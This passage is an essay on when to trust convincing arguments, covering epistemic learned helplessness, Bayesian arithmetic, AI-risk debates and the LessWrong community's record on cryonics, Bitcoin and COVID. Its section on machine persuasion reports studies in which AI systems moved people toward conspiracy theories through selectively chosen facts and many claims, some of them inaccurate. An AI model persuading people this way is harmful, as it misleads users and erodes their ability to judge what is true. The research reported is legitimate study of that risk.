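In 2010 a commenter on Newsome's essay offered a stronger defence of compartmentalization. The commenter wrote that minds, like warships, have compartments to limit the spread of damage, and gave the example of a biochemist whose book claimed that the machinery inside cells could not have evolved gradually. The commenter, a layman, believed he could refute every argument in the book within five minutes. He thought the biochemist had let his religion influence his work, and would have avoided a gross professional error by keeping the two apart, as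 most religious scientists do. The commenter considered the Singularity another mistaken idea, and an immensely harmful one unless people kept it in its compartment.

The comparison with a warship leaves out the fact that mental compartments also keep out corrections. A person who never tests his religion and biology against each other will not find out which of them is wrong. Compartments limit the harm that a bad belief does but make the belief last longer. That tradeoff is good only for someone who has no means of correcting the belief anyway.

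Anna Salamon, replying under her own post on compartmentalization that September, agreed that there was a danger. She said that people who believe in hell behave normally if they seldom think about it, but may let the fear of hell govern everything they do once they work out the consequences. She thought the damage came from one avoidable step, which was letting a supposed fact overwrite the other things they know. Another reader described avoiding this step after losing a belief in God, by keeping the old moral rules until there were good reasons to change particular ones.

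Salamon went further in October 2010 with *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*. She admitted that she hesitated to think about Pascal's wager, or about whether she lived in a computer simulation, because she was afraid of becoming disoriented and believing something false. She called the view behind this fear "Ostrich Theory", the idea that people act more sensibly if they stop thinking. Her evidence for it included most early Communists, friends who would not click on video game user agreements because they insisted on literal honesty, and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who murdered people as the Unabomber. She thought Kaczynski's beliefs were about as crazy as most people's, and that he was unusual mainly in acting on them.

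One commenter objected that her examples showed people putting ideals above their own interests because of their values, not because they reasoned too much. The objection is fair for some examples, such as keeping kosher, which doesn't depend on an unusually long chain of argument.

Her remedy was to treat explicit reasoning like a friend who is often wrong. People who know which subjects the friend gets wrong can listen safely. So she advised them to study the track record of each source of beliefs, including experts, customs, gut feelings and arguments, and to expect long chains of reasoning to fail more often than seems likely. She conceded in a footnote that, according to Yudkowsky, studies show people cannot discount a source this way even when they know its faults, but she still thought that keeping track should help.

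Salamon's method also requires a record to study. People can learn how often their arguments about investments or diets go wrong, because they see the results. In 2010 nobody had such a record for arguments about machines smarter than humans.

### Velikovsky and his rivals

Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* begins with a friend's complaint that most people lack the skill of accepting a conclusion when given a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed for a few hours, then decided that teaching this skill would be a terrible idea.

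When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history and described Venus as a comet. Velikovsky seemed so obviously correct that Alexander could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he read them, they were so devastating that he could not believe he had fallen for Velikovsky's account. Then the replies to the rebuttals won him back, and he changed sides several more times.

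Alexander escaped by reading other crackpots. One explained Noah's Flood as a memory of Atlantis, and others as a memory of a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each seemed practically to have proved his case, but at most one could be right, so Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He had no wish to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he chose to believe the professors. If someone now brings him a good argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

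The rival crackpots are the most useful part of the essay, because they turn a vague feeling of modesty into a test: anyone can check whether they have been convinced by arguments that contradict each other. Yudkowsky could have applied it to himself. In 1997 it seemed clear to him that a superintelligence would be moral, and a few years later it seemed clear that one would be lethal by default, so at least one of those arguments had convinced him of something false.

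Alexander applied the policy narrowly himself, saying that he trusts his reasoning on most subjects. He thought the average uneducated person should apply it far more widely, because otherwise any politician, dishonest salesman or smooth-talking lover could argue them into anything. In his view, their best defence is to refuse every belief that sounds weird. He wrote that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for "99% of people, 99% of the time", or at least the last skill anyone should learn. He gave no evidence for these figures and probably meant them only as emphasis.

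Newsome had noticed that the best thinkers he knew took ideas seriously, and inferred that the habit made them such good thinkers. Alexander suggested that they might instead be the only people who could do it without immediate disaster. Even they make exceptions. Alexander had never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, the Doomsday Argument or Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, yet he had never met anyone who fully accepted these ideas and lived accordingly. A friend had told him of one man who became a religious fundamentalist because of Pascal's wager. Alexander said that this man took ideas seriously, and that everyone else did so only partly at best.

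Alexander's next examples were terrorists and doctors. Terrorists tend to be well-off and educated, and many are engineers. He guessed that clever engineers have never lost an argument badly enough to learn to distrust good ones, so when Osama bin Laden offers them a good argument for terrorism, they accept it. This guess has the same weakness as Goetz's theory, since Alexander did not show that these men became terrorists because of arguments rather than friends or anger.

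Doctors offer a better case for ignoring good arguments. Alexander once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the most exciting new studies, and then that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. Alexander thought doctors ignored the new studies because so many are wrong. But doctors can rely on researchers to repeat the trials, and on institutions to combine the results and advise them on what to believe. A doctor who ignores a good new idea usually adopts it a few years late. In 2000 AI risk had no trials and no institution to evaluate them, so anyone who ignored the argument until it was settled was waiting for work that nobody was doing.

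Alexander wrote that people who never develop epistemic learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky. But he ended by conceding that they are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong, and make it well enough known that others begin to consider it. He was glad that such people exist, but also that most people are not like them.

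### How much a convincing argument is worth

Alexander's mathematical reason for his policy was that one should keep one's prior if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 strange claims are true, so that each claim has a prior probability of 1%. A reader studies the best argument for each claim and finds it convincing for 90 of the 100 true ones. How much she should trust a convincing argument depends on how many of the 9,900 false claims also convince her.

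| Share of false claims that convince her | False claims that convince her | True claims that convince her | Chance that a convincing claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,910 | 90 | 1% |
| 30% | 2,970 | 90 | about 3% |
| 1% | 99 | 90 | about 48% |

If *t* is the share of true claims that convince her, *f* the share of false ones and *p* the prior, the new probability is

*tp / (tp + f(1 − p))*

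Getting better at recognising true claims hardly helps her. If she accepted all 100 true claims and still fell for 30% of the false ones, a convincing claim would have a 3.3% chance of being true instead of 2.9%. Cutting the share of false claims that fool her from 30% to 1% would instead raise the chance to 48%. This supports Alexander's advice to learn to spot bad arguments before practising following arguments to their conclusions.

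In the first row, true and false claims convince the reader equally often. They therefore also fail to convince her equally often, so her finding an argument silly is no evidence against it. Alexander did not mention this consequence. Someone who says he can't judge arguments about AI can't then reject one because it sounds ridiculous. He has to rely on his prior, which must come from somewhere else, such as the record of earlier predictions of doom.

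The mathematics also doesn't justify everything Alexander said he would do. He claimed that he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the argument about the Bronze Age was right. But someone who keeps a prior of 1% still sees a 1% chance that it is right, and a chance that small can matter. The homeowner with the old wiring had good reason to act on a probability of 2%. When everyone's life is at stake, a 3% chance of disaster could justify a great deal of work if the work reduces the danger. Persuaders can exploit this reasoning, though, as Pascal's mugger did.

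The same figures explain one of Salamon's rules. She told readers to be suspicious if their beliefs swing with whatever they last read, and never to hold a belief they can predict they will revise in a particular direction. In the second row of the table, the reader finds 3,060 arguments convincing and raises her probability for each claim to 2.9%. She lowers it to about 0.14% for each of the other 6,940, because only ten of those claims are true. Her average probability across all 10,000 is still 1%. Someone who expects to finish Velikovsky's book convinced whether or not he is right should discount the book before opening it.

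People differ in how much they need to do this. One commenter on Salamon's post had studied Scientology since 1995 to campaign against it, and used its jargon so fluently that some former members refused to believe the commenter had never belonged. Despite all that reading, the commenter had never felt any wish to join. Anyone who uses the formula has to estimate *f* for themselves, one subject at a time, and Alexander's rival crackpots are a good way to do it.

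### Knowing that an argument is misleading

Taking ideas seriously is close to what philosophers have long called following the argument where it leads. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl argues that people should sometimes refuse to do this. A person can find every step of an argument compelling, fail to locate the mistake, and still know that the argument is misleading. A schoolchild who reads an algebraic "proof" that 1 equals 2 may not notice the line that divides by zero, but she would be foolish to become any less sure that 1 and 2 are different numbers.

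More surprisingly, Fantl argues in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* that amateurs can in some situations be safer from misleading arguments than experts are. The table suggests one reason. An expert nearly always finds the flaw in a bad argument from her own field, so when she finds none, she has strong evidence that the argument is sound. An amateur, like a schoolchild reading a surprising mathematical proof, nearly always fails to find a flaw, whether the argument is good or bad, so she learns nothing from failing.

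Fantl also thinks people should often avoid debating arguments they know to be misleading, because someone who has decided not to change his mind may have to manipulate the other person to keep the debate going. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that people can engage fruitfully with claims they know to be false even when they don't intend to change their minds.

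Fantl's defence applies to people who know that a conclusion is false, and much less to those who merely find it unlikely. The schoolchild knows that 1 does not equal 2, but nobody in 2000 knew that advanced AI would be safe. Most people who dismissed the argument for AI risk had only an impression that such things don't happen.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly interprets the Socratic ideal in a way that fits Alexander better. In "Following the Argument Where It Leads", he takes it to mean roughly that a person would have responded reasonably if the evidence had been different. By that standard, someone who ignores all clever arguments about the Bronze Age can still meet the ideal, as long as he would change his mind if archaeologists found something unexpected and most of them changed theirs. He would fail to meet it if nothing could change his mind.

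### What the policy would have done to AI risk

Anyone following Alexander's policy in 2000 would have rejected the argument that AI might destroy humanity, because it sounded like science fiction and very few professors endorsed it. But the same person would also have rejected the Singularity Institute's argument, made that year, that people should build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Donors whom the institute convinced at its founding funded a plan that its author later considered lethal. For an ordinary person at the time, ignoring the whole subject was probably the better choice.

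By May 2023 the same policy led to a different conclusion. Someone who defers to eminent researchers would have seen Hinton and Bengio sign the statement on extinction, and should have started to take the danger seriously. So the policy does allow people to learn, but with a delay that in this case lasted more than two decades. It also depends on other people not following it. If everyone had ignored strange arguments about AI, researchers would have had fewer writings on the subject to react to, and the statement might have come later or never.

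Deferring to experts can also fail outright. A law student who had been studying eugenics in the United States commented on Alexander's repost that virtually everyone involved had very good legal and scientific arguments for forced sterilisation. When the Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student considered wrong about everything else, and he gave no reasons. Alexander had recommended both refusing weird ideas and trusting prestigious people, but in the 1920s the first rule might have led a citizen to oppose sterilisation and the second would probably have led them to support it.

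The programmer Maciej Cegłowski used a version of the policy to argue against concern about AI risk in a 2016 talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He disputed several steps in Bostrom's reasoning, but he also urged his audience to take the outside view, judging a claim by the record of similar claims rather than by its internal reasoning. He asked them to imagine strangers in robes and beads coming to the door with an argument that nobody can refute. Most people would sensibly conclude that the strangers belonged to a cult. Cegłowski thought that belief in a coming superintelligence resembled a religion, and that it flattered clever programmers by making them the most important people in history.

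One problem with this approach is that people can choose which track record they compare a claim with. In 1939 a few physicists warned President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might destroy a whole port, which must also have sounded like a magazine story. Anyone who compared them with prophets of doom would have dismissed their warning. The physicists did have experiments on splitting uranium that other laboratories could repeat, while the case for an intelligence explosion in 2016 had no evidence as solid. But Cegłowski's picture of robed strangers was already out of date, because many leading AI researchers had signed the open letter on safety the year before.

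A critic of MIRI described a further danger in a LessWrong discussion, imagining two executives at a company about to build an AI as capable as a person. One thinks MIRI is wrong for many reasons but wants to talk to its staff anyway to see what they can learn. The other calls this epistemic learned helplessness, says it would cost too much, and tells the engineers to switch the machine on. That is an odd use of the phrase, since Alexander's policy is to ignore arguments, not to seek them out. Yet an executive who did follow Alexander's policy could listen politely to every warning and still switch the machine on. Ignoring an argument about AI matters more when a developer does it, because the developer goes on building the AI, while most people's lives have little effect on the outcome.

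The critic was answering a commenter who had the opposite worry. The commenter thought people working on AI safety must not be helpless about their own subject, because they would never follow a thought far enough to do good work if they kept stopping to multiply the probabilities of their assumptions or ask which clever person disagreed. The critic replied that one can explore an exotic hypothesis in detail without first becoming confident that it is true. This seems right, and it limits the harm Alexander's policy can do to research.

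About ten years after the original essay, Alexander defended looking closely at the evidence for conspiracy theories. He had mocked the opposing view, that people should dismiss such theories without examining them, as "fideism", or reliance on faith. Scott Aaronson partly disagreed. He wrote that cranks email him every day about mathematics, physics and now AI, and that because he can't explain at length why each is mistaken, he has to fall back on deciding that the sender seems like an idiot.

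Alexander accepted much of this and told young readers to trust experts over their own judgement as a first approximation. But he warned that others can easily exploit this trust. His example was a *New York Times* article that reported that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers and strongly implied that most opposed them. In the underlying survey, 19% opposed them and the rest were unsure or had not answered.

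He also wrote that telling people not to do something unless they are smart and sophisticated is useless, because everyone believes they are. This undermines his earlier claim about 99% of people, since hardly anyone will put themselves in the 99%. His new suggestion does not require readers to know how clever they are. If the evidence for a strange idea looks overwhelming but the idea also resembles a typical conspiracy theory, they can note both facts and leave the conflict unresolved, perhaps for years. This approach suits questions that can wait. He had once taken it with Atlantis and suffered very little embarrassment.

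### When a machine makes the argument

In 2013, Alexander worried about experts who had spent their lives refining their arguments and could easily out-argue him. Such experts are scarce, and most are busy with other things, but chatbots are widely available.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In the first three, each persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included random members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and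 professional canvassers. The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000.

In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 14 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. In the first, they beat the debaters by 6 points. For the second, Hackenburg and his colleagues gave debaters a coaching tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at key moments, but the coached debaters still trailed by about 4 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the original debaters took about a minute and a half to send 54. In the third experiment, the AI systems beat the canvassers by 5.9 points.

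In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The experiments on policy do not measure the likelihood ratio directly, since most of the positions were not simply true or false. But they suggest that the AI succeeded by making so many claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how persuasive a speaker was, and accurate and inaccurate claims did about equally well. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion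 with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg's team, estimated that 29.7% of the checkable claims were inaccurate under the conditions that made AI most persuasive.

A speaker who can argue equally well for anything raises both *t* and *f*. Suppose a skilled machine raises the share of true claims that convince our reader from 90% to 95%, and the share of false ones from 30% to 90%. She now hears better arguments, but a claim that convinces her has about a 1% chance of being true, down from 3%.

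Other researchers have come closer to measuring these shares. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while either a paid human or an AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urged them towards a particular answer. The AI was more persuasive than the humans whether the answer was right or wrong, so it raised scores when it was truthful and lowered them when it was not. Its influence faded over repeated encounters, while the humans' influence did not. Perhaps some of the quiz-takers were learning to discount persuasive arguments, a form of epistemic learned helplessness.

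Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran the clearest test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size was within the range of chance, so on average people moved about as far towards falsehood as towards truth.

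Very large changes of mind were a better guide. Among participants who heard the case against the theory, 16% moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position, compared with only 7% of those who heard the case in favour. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which would raise a prior of 1% to a little over 2%. Alexander's assumption that convincing arguments carry no information was slightly too pessimistic for these participants, but the error doesn't make much practical difference.

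Checking individual facts would not have protected participants. Most of the AI's claims for the conspiracy theories were accurate, and it misled people largely by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the first experiment, belief rose by 10.7 points even in the most accurate quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations.

After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and the AI corrected its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This is encouraging, but it also resembles Alexander's experience with Velikovsky, in which every new reply won him over. The experiment does not show whether the correction worked because it was true or because it came last.

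Two facts make these results less worrying. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Someone who waits a few months before acting on a chatbot's argument will probably find it much less persuasive, although the donors had given their money immediately. The study also used paid volunteers who typed to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, and few people give a political message that much attention.

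In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the conspiracy theory before and after talking to one of four newer AI systems. Hearing the case against the theory cut the share who would publish a post supporting it by about 24 percentage points. Hearing the case in favour raised that share by at most 9 points, and the increase could have been due to chance. Many participants came to believe more in a conspiracy theory without becoming much more willing to say so in public. This fits the pattern described by the commenter with the warship, although people may also just have feared looking foolish.

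The likelihood ratio also depends on the speaker's instructions. When Costello and colleagues told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the case for a conspiracy theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while the case against still lowered it by 11. Part of the difference arose because the AI sometimes argued against a theory it was told to promote. GPT-5.2, a newer system, mostly did this even without being told to be truthful, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same instructions, raised belief by 23 points. A persuasive argument from a system that sticks to the truth is evidence, and someone following Alexander's policy would ignore it. But people reading the argument usually cannot see what instructions the system was given.

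## Cryonics, Bitcoin and other strange ideas: how the habit did elsewhere

Alexander learned how gullible he was about ancient history by counting the rival theories that had convinced him. We can test the rationalist community in a similar way by looking at how its members' strange ideas other than AI risk turned out. If most came to nothing, AI risk may have been a lucky pick, but the habit of taking strange ideas seriously deserves more credit if several did well.

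### Cryonics

Cryonics providers cool a person's body or head to about −196 °C as soon as possible after death. They charge roughly $30,000 to $200,000 and have never revived anyone.

Critics took LessWrong's interest in cryonics as proof that its members were gullible. In January 2014 Alexander, who posted there as Yvain, used the site's latest annual survey to argue the opposite. He compared newcomers, who had been there for less than six months and had no karma (the points that members give each other's posts and comments), with long-standing members, who had been there for over two years and had more than 1,000 karma. Only 20 of the newcomers had read at least a quarter of the site's core essays, while two-thirds of the long-standing members had read nearly all of them.

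| | Newcomers | Long-standing members |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 93 | 134 |
| Average time in the community | 1.3 months | 4.5 years |
| Average estimate of the chance that a typical cryonics patient will be revived | 21% | 15% |
| Had signed up | 0% | 13% |
| Rejected signing up | 48% | 25% |

The gap between the estimates could be due to chance. Its p-value was below 0.1, so even if the groups agreed, a gap this large would appear in as many as one survey in ten. Alexander admitted that this was weak evidence, but the previous year's survey had found a similar gap, 15% against 12%. The gap in sign-ups is much too large to be due to chance. If newcomers signed up at a rate of 13%, the probability of finding none among 93 would be about one in 400,000.

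Alexander explained the pattern with a story about a badly designed lottery that sells only ten tickets, at $1 each, for a $1 million jackpot. Goofus calculates that a ticket is worth $100,000 on average, finds this interesting and walks away, reasoning that everyone knows lotteries are for stupid people. Gallant does the same calculation and buys all ten tickets. Goofus would walk away even if he thought the odds were better than Gallant did. In Alexander's view, newcomers treated a 21% chance of immortality as Goofus treated the lottery, while experienced members were harder to convince but more willing to act. He added that this was not an argument for cryonics.

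One of his readers, Mitchell Porter, noticed that the averages might combine two kinds of long-standing member. Another reader had sorted the survey's members with at least 1,000 karma by what they planned to do.

| Plans of high-karma members | Number | Median estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not want to sign up | 32 | 1% | 0.8% |
| Still considering it | 44 | 5% | 7.0% |
| Want to, but have not done so | 29 | 25% | 32.1% |
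| Signed up | 18 | 21.5% | 26.6% |

Members who had signed up for cryonics gave it about a 26% chance of working on average, and the others about 12%. Porter concluded that nobody had found a group that was both more sceptical than the newcomers and readier to act, since the members who had signed up were also the ones who had more confidence in it.

This objection refutes Alexander's headline, but not all of his argument. The newcomers' average was 21%, so some of them must have thought cryonics fairly likely to work, and none had signed up. A reader pointed out that the newcomers needed the same breakdown to show how many of them were failing to act on their beliefs. The long-standing members were not all Gallants either. Of the 47 who had signed up or wanted to, 29 had not done it, and those 29 gave higher estimates on average than any other group. Some lived where no provider operated,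 and others hadn't got around to it.

The readers suggested several other reasons why experienced members might sign up more often. Experienced members were probably older and had more money, and more of them may have lived near San Francisco, where they would meet people who had already signed up. People who liked such ideas from the start may have been more likely to stay on the site. The average newcomer had been on the site for about six weeks, barely enough time to choose a provider and arrange to pay for it.

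Social pressure is the hardest of these to rule out. One reader saw no mystery, since a community that promotes cryonics will persuade some of its members to buy it. Someone, apparently Alexander, replied that the mystery was how it could also persuade them that cryonics probably wouldn't work. But people can join in their friends' plans without sharing their optimism. In a later survey of Alexander's blog readers, 78% said they would be at least a little more interested in cryonics if their five closest friends or relatives signed up.

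Later data supported Porter more than Alexander. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* found that 47 of 2,565 respondents had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork. That is under 2%, but about 50,000 times the rate in the world's population. Respondents who had signed up or were considering it thought revival more likely than the rest did. People with higher incomes were slightly less interested, so having money does not seem to create the interest, though it may affect who can afford to sign up. The pressure to agree also left room for dissent, since 14% of those who answered a question about their frustrations with the site named its enthusiasm for cryonics.

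Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and long-standing member, made the most ambitious attempt to settle the matter in *LessWrong and cryonics*, which pooled five surveys from 2009 to 2014. About 2,500 of the 3,920 responses included all three answers he needed. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, people's estimates correlated with their willingness to sign up at 0.27. Karma correlated with willingness at only 0.06, and with the estimates at −0.04. The two karma correlations are in the direction Alexander described, but they are tiny, partly because a few members had enormous karma scores. Gwern wrote code to compare a model in which experience affects sign-ups directly with one in which only belief does, but he never published a result.

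So the surveys give good evidence that people who believed in cryonics were more likely to pay for it, but very little evidence that LessWrong taught anyone to act on their beliefs. They also can't show that members were hard to fool. As one commenter complained, even the most sceptical of Alexander's groups was far more credulous than neuroscientists. In the 2016 survey, people who worked in biology and neuroscience were less interested in cryonics than people who worked with computers.

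Another commenter listed what has to go right. The patient must die in a way that allows quick cooling, the process must preserve enough of the brain, and the company must keep the body cold. Revival must then become possible and affordable, and somebody must choose to do it. If each of these five steps has an independent 50% chance, the whole has

*0.5⁵ ≈ 3%*

The long-standing members' 15% requires each step to have about a 68% chance of success. That is defensible, but slightly too much optimism at every step produces a total that is much too high. Raising the chance of each step to 80%, for example, raises the total to 33%.

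### Bitcoin

Nobody knows yet whether cryonics works, but Bitcoin, a digital currency that no government or bank issues, has a public price. LessWrong's members were unusually close to Bitcoin's origins. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor, had described a similar system in 1998, and Bitcoin's founding paper cites it. Hal Finney, who took part in the 1998 debate about the Singularity on the Extropians list, was the first person besides Bitcoin's inventor to make a transaction.

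Alexander reviewed what the community did with this advantage in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (January 2018). The site's first post on Bitcoin appeared in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. It came from "Clippy", a member who pretended to be an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips and was looking for a way to earn money. *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011) dates Dai's comments on the post to 25 February. Others soon wrote about Bitcoin too, and a later thread, *Less Wrong used to like Bitcoin before it was cool*, lists seven earlier articles about it.

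In the 2011 discussion, Gwern gave Bitcoin somewhere between no chance and a 0.1% chance of replacing a fairly large national currency, in which case a coin would be worth $10,000 or more. To be cautious he halved the price to $5,000, took the middle of his range, 0.05%, and concluded that a coin was worth $25. He had put a decimal point in the wrong place. The correct sum is

*5,000 × 0.0005 = $2.50*

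This was still more than a coin cost, so he was right to favour buying, but the margin was a tenth of what he thought. Dai replied that anyone who valued a coin at $25 should buy some, at under $2 each, instead of generating them on a computer.

Gwern also quoted the blogger Mencius Moldbug, who imagined Bitcoin replacing all the world's money. He put the total at $100 trillion, or about $4.8 million for each of 21 million coins. Even at odds of a million to one, a coin would be worth $4.80. Moldbug thought the odds were better than that and advised people to buy a few coins, but no more than ten. The argument looks like Pascal's mugging, except that the world has only so much money, so nobody could make a bad bet look good by promising a bigger prize.

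In a survey of Alexander's blog readers, 15% of those who had come from LessWrong had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency by December 2017, and 3% had made more than $100,000. Of all respondents, 9% had made more than $1,000. As a rough comparison, Shen (2018), in *41% of Americans Say They Won’t Ever Invest In Cryptocurrencies*, reported a poll in which about 8% of Americans had invested in cryptocurrency at all.

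These figures put LessWrong's members ahead of the public, but a group with so many programmers would be expected to do better than the public. Nobody compared them with people in similar jobs who had never visited the site. The figures also make the group look worse than it was, because they include some people who joined after the price rose or were students with nothing to invest. In the same survey, the correlation between how favourably people viewed the rationalist community and their cryptocurrency profits was only 0.07.

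Alexander gave the community a C and himself an F. He had agreed with the early posts and looked up how to buy bitcoins, but gave up because the instructions were technical and looked like a lot of work. In 2016 he advised his father to buy Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, but never bought any himself. His father multiplied his money by a hundred. Alexander thought the community had recognised the opportunity and then mostly failed to act on it. This is Goofus's mistake, which Alexander had credited experienced members with avoiding four years earlier.

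His readers thought this was too harsh, because acting on the idea took much more than a dollar. One who made about $500,000 had spent five hours learning how Bitcoin worked and several days moving money through several exchanges, any of which might have lost it. Another bought ten coins at around $10 each and lost them when the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed. A third lost 200 coins to hackers. Buyers also had to resist selling. One commenter calculated that someone with $100,000 who put 5% of it into Bitcoin in early 2011 and prudently restored that share every quarter would have had $414,000 by the end of 2017. Holding the original coins would have earned many times more.

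Yudkowsky saw nothing to regret. Thousands of professionals who specialise in making money had also heard of Bitcoin and stayed out. He asked which general way of thinking would have led people to buy and hold it without leading them into many other mistakes. He argued that someone willing to gamble on Bitcoin in 2011 would have lost money on three or four other schemes that promised 5,000-fold returns, and would have been too discouraged to try again.

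Alexander had written that people who act on arguments from an enormous possible gain end up worse off almost every time, but that only one of those arguments has to be right. The arithmetic supports this for small bets. Ten bitcoins cost about $9 in early 2011 and were worth $116,000 when he wrote. If each attempt also takes five hours, and an hour is worth $20, one such success pays for more than a thousand failures. Yudkowsky's three or four failed schemes would hardly matter to someone who could bear the disappointment.

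This defence does not extend to AI risk, because a person can bet $9 on each of a hundred strange ideas but can't devote a career to each. Cryonics is in between, because a customer pays tens of thousands of dollars and never finds out whether the bet failed.

The early discussion of Bitcoin also suggests distrusting experts who have not read what they are criticising. A layperson can check this without being able to judge the cryptography. One early enthusiast recalled that many economists and cryptographers who scoffed at Bitcoin raised objections that its short founding paper had already answered. For example, they asked what would happen if the operator reversed payments, when the point of the design was to have no operator. But foolish critics are easier to remember after the price has risen ten-thousandfold, and the people who warned about theft were right.

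Cryptocurrency did eventually pay for work on AI risk. About half of MIRI's funding in 2017 came from cryptocurrency donations. In *The Inevitable Speech About Crypto*, Alexander thanked Vitalik Buterin, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb for supporting the community's organisations, then discussed cryptocurrency's Ponzi schemes. The community can't take all the credit for these fortunes, since Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, seems to have taken up cryptocurrency before he discovered LessWrong. MIRI also missed a large gain. In 2014 it received about $500,000 worth of a cryptocurrency called Ripple and sold the coins, which would have been worth about $50 million by early 2018.

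### COVID-19

Some members of the community prepared for the COVID-19 pandemic before most American officials did, but they were following epidemiologists who had raised the alarm weeks earlier. Dated posts don't support the stronger claim, made by some members, that the community saw the pandemic coming before almost anyone else. *Experts shmexperts* (2020) records that Imperial College London had estimated by 25 January 2020 that each infected person infected 2.6 others, and that Robin Hanson recognised in the first half of February that the virus would spread widely. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum raised the subject on 26 January. According to *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early*, LessWrong's first post on the subject was a cautious one that recommended vitamins, the next came on 5 February, and the site's posts became really worried only in mid-to-late February. The best-known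 warning, Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), compared the public to subjects in an experiment who stayed in a smoke-filled room because the people around them seemed calm. It was published on 27 February, in a week when American share prices had already fallen about 13% from their peak. Falkovich had acted earlier, selling a tenth of his shares and buying respirators and beans soon after Yudkowsky asked on 17 February how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. Alexander's *Coronavirus* (2020) followed on 2 March, with a note that his confidence in it was very weak. Members were slower to give up their caution than to adopt it, and *How we failed* recalls that the community was slow to resume fairly safe activities, such as meeting outdoors, even after full vaccination.

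### Newsome's list

People talk about Bitcoin because its price rose. If it had failed, nobody would have written a retrospective, and the 2011 thread would be one of many forgotten discussions of odd schemes. A fairer test needs a list written before the results were known. Newsome's *Taking Ideas Seriously* gave one in August 2010, naming five ideas that he thought both society and LessWrong should take much more seriously.

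| Newsome's idea | What has happened since 2010 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risks and how to prevent them | No such catastrophe; more researchers study the subject | Too early for the danger itself |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose machine that builds things atom by atom | Not so far |
| The technological singularity | Leading AI researchers now share the concern | The best of the five, though its outcome is open |
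| Cryonics | Nobody has revived a patient | Too early |
| World economic collapse | A deep recession in 2020, then a recovery | Has not happened |

These grades are rough, because Newsome gave no dates or probabilities. He was telling people to examine the ideas, and an idea can be worth examining even if it comes to nothing. He had examined cryonics and rejected it for himself as a result. He also thought people under 30 in general had reasons not to sign up, but didn't want to explain them because he would first have had to write about when the Singularity would come.

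Warnings about existential risk, the danger that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its future, are especially hard to grade. Extinction would leave nobody to credit the people who warned of it, and survival is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the risk were 1% a year, humanity would have had about an 85% chance of surviving the sixteen years since Newsome wrote, and if it were 0.1% a year, about 98%. Survival is less than 1.2 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, so the years since 2010 should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

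Nanotechnology is a clearer case, because Yudkowsky had committed himself to more than Newsome did. His 1999 plan was partly to build AI before nanotechnology arrived. Powerful AI took longer than he hoped, and the nanomachines have still not appeared. People who gave nanotechnology a small chance of arriving by now made no obvious mistake, but Yudkowsky had based his timetable on it.

Newsome wrote about economic collapse less than two years after the financial crisis of 2008, when the idea was hardly strange. Stockpiling some food would have cost little, but someone who sold all their American shares that month and stayed out of the market would have missed a more than fivefold rise by the end of 2025.

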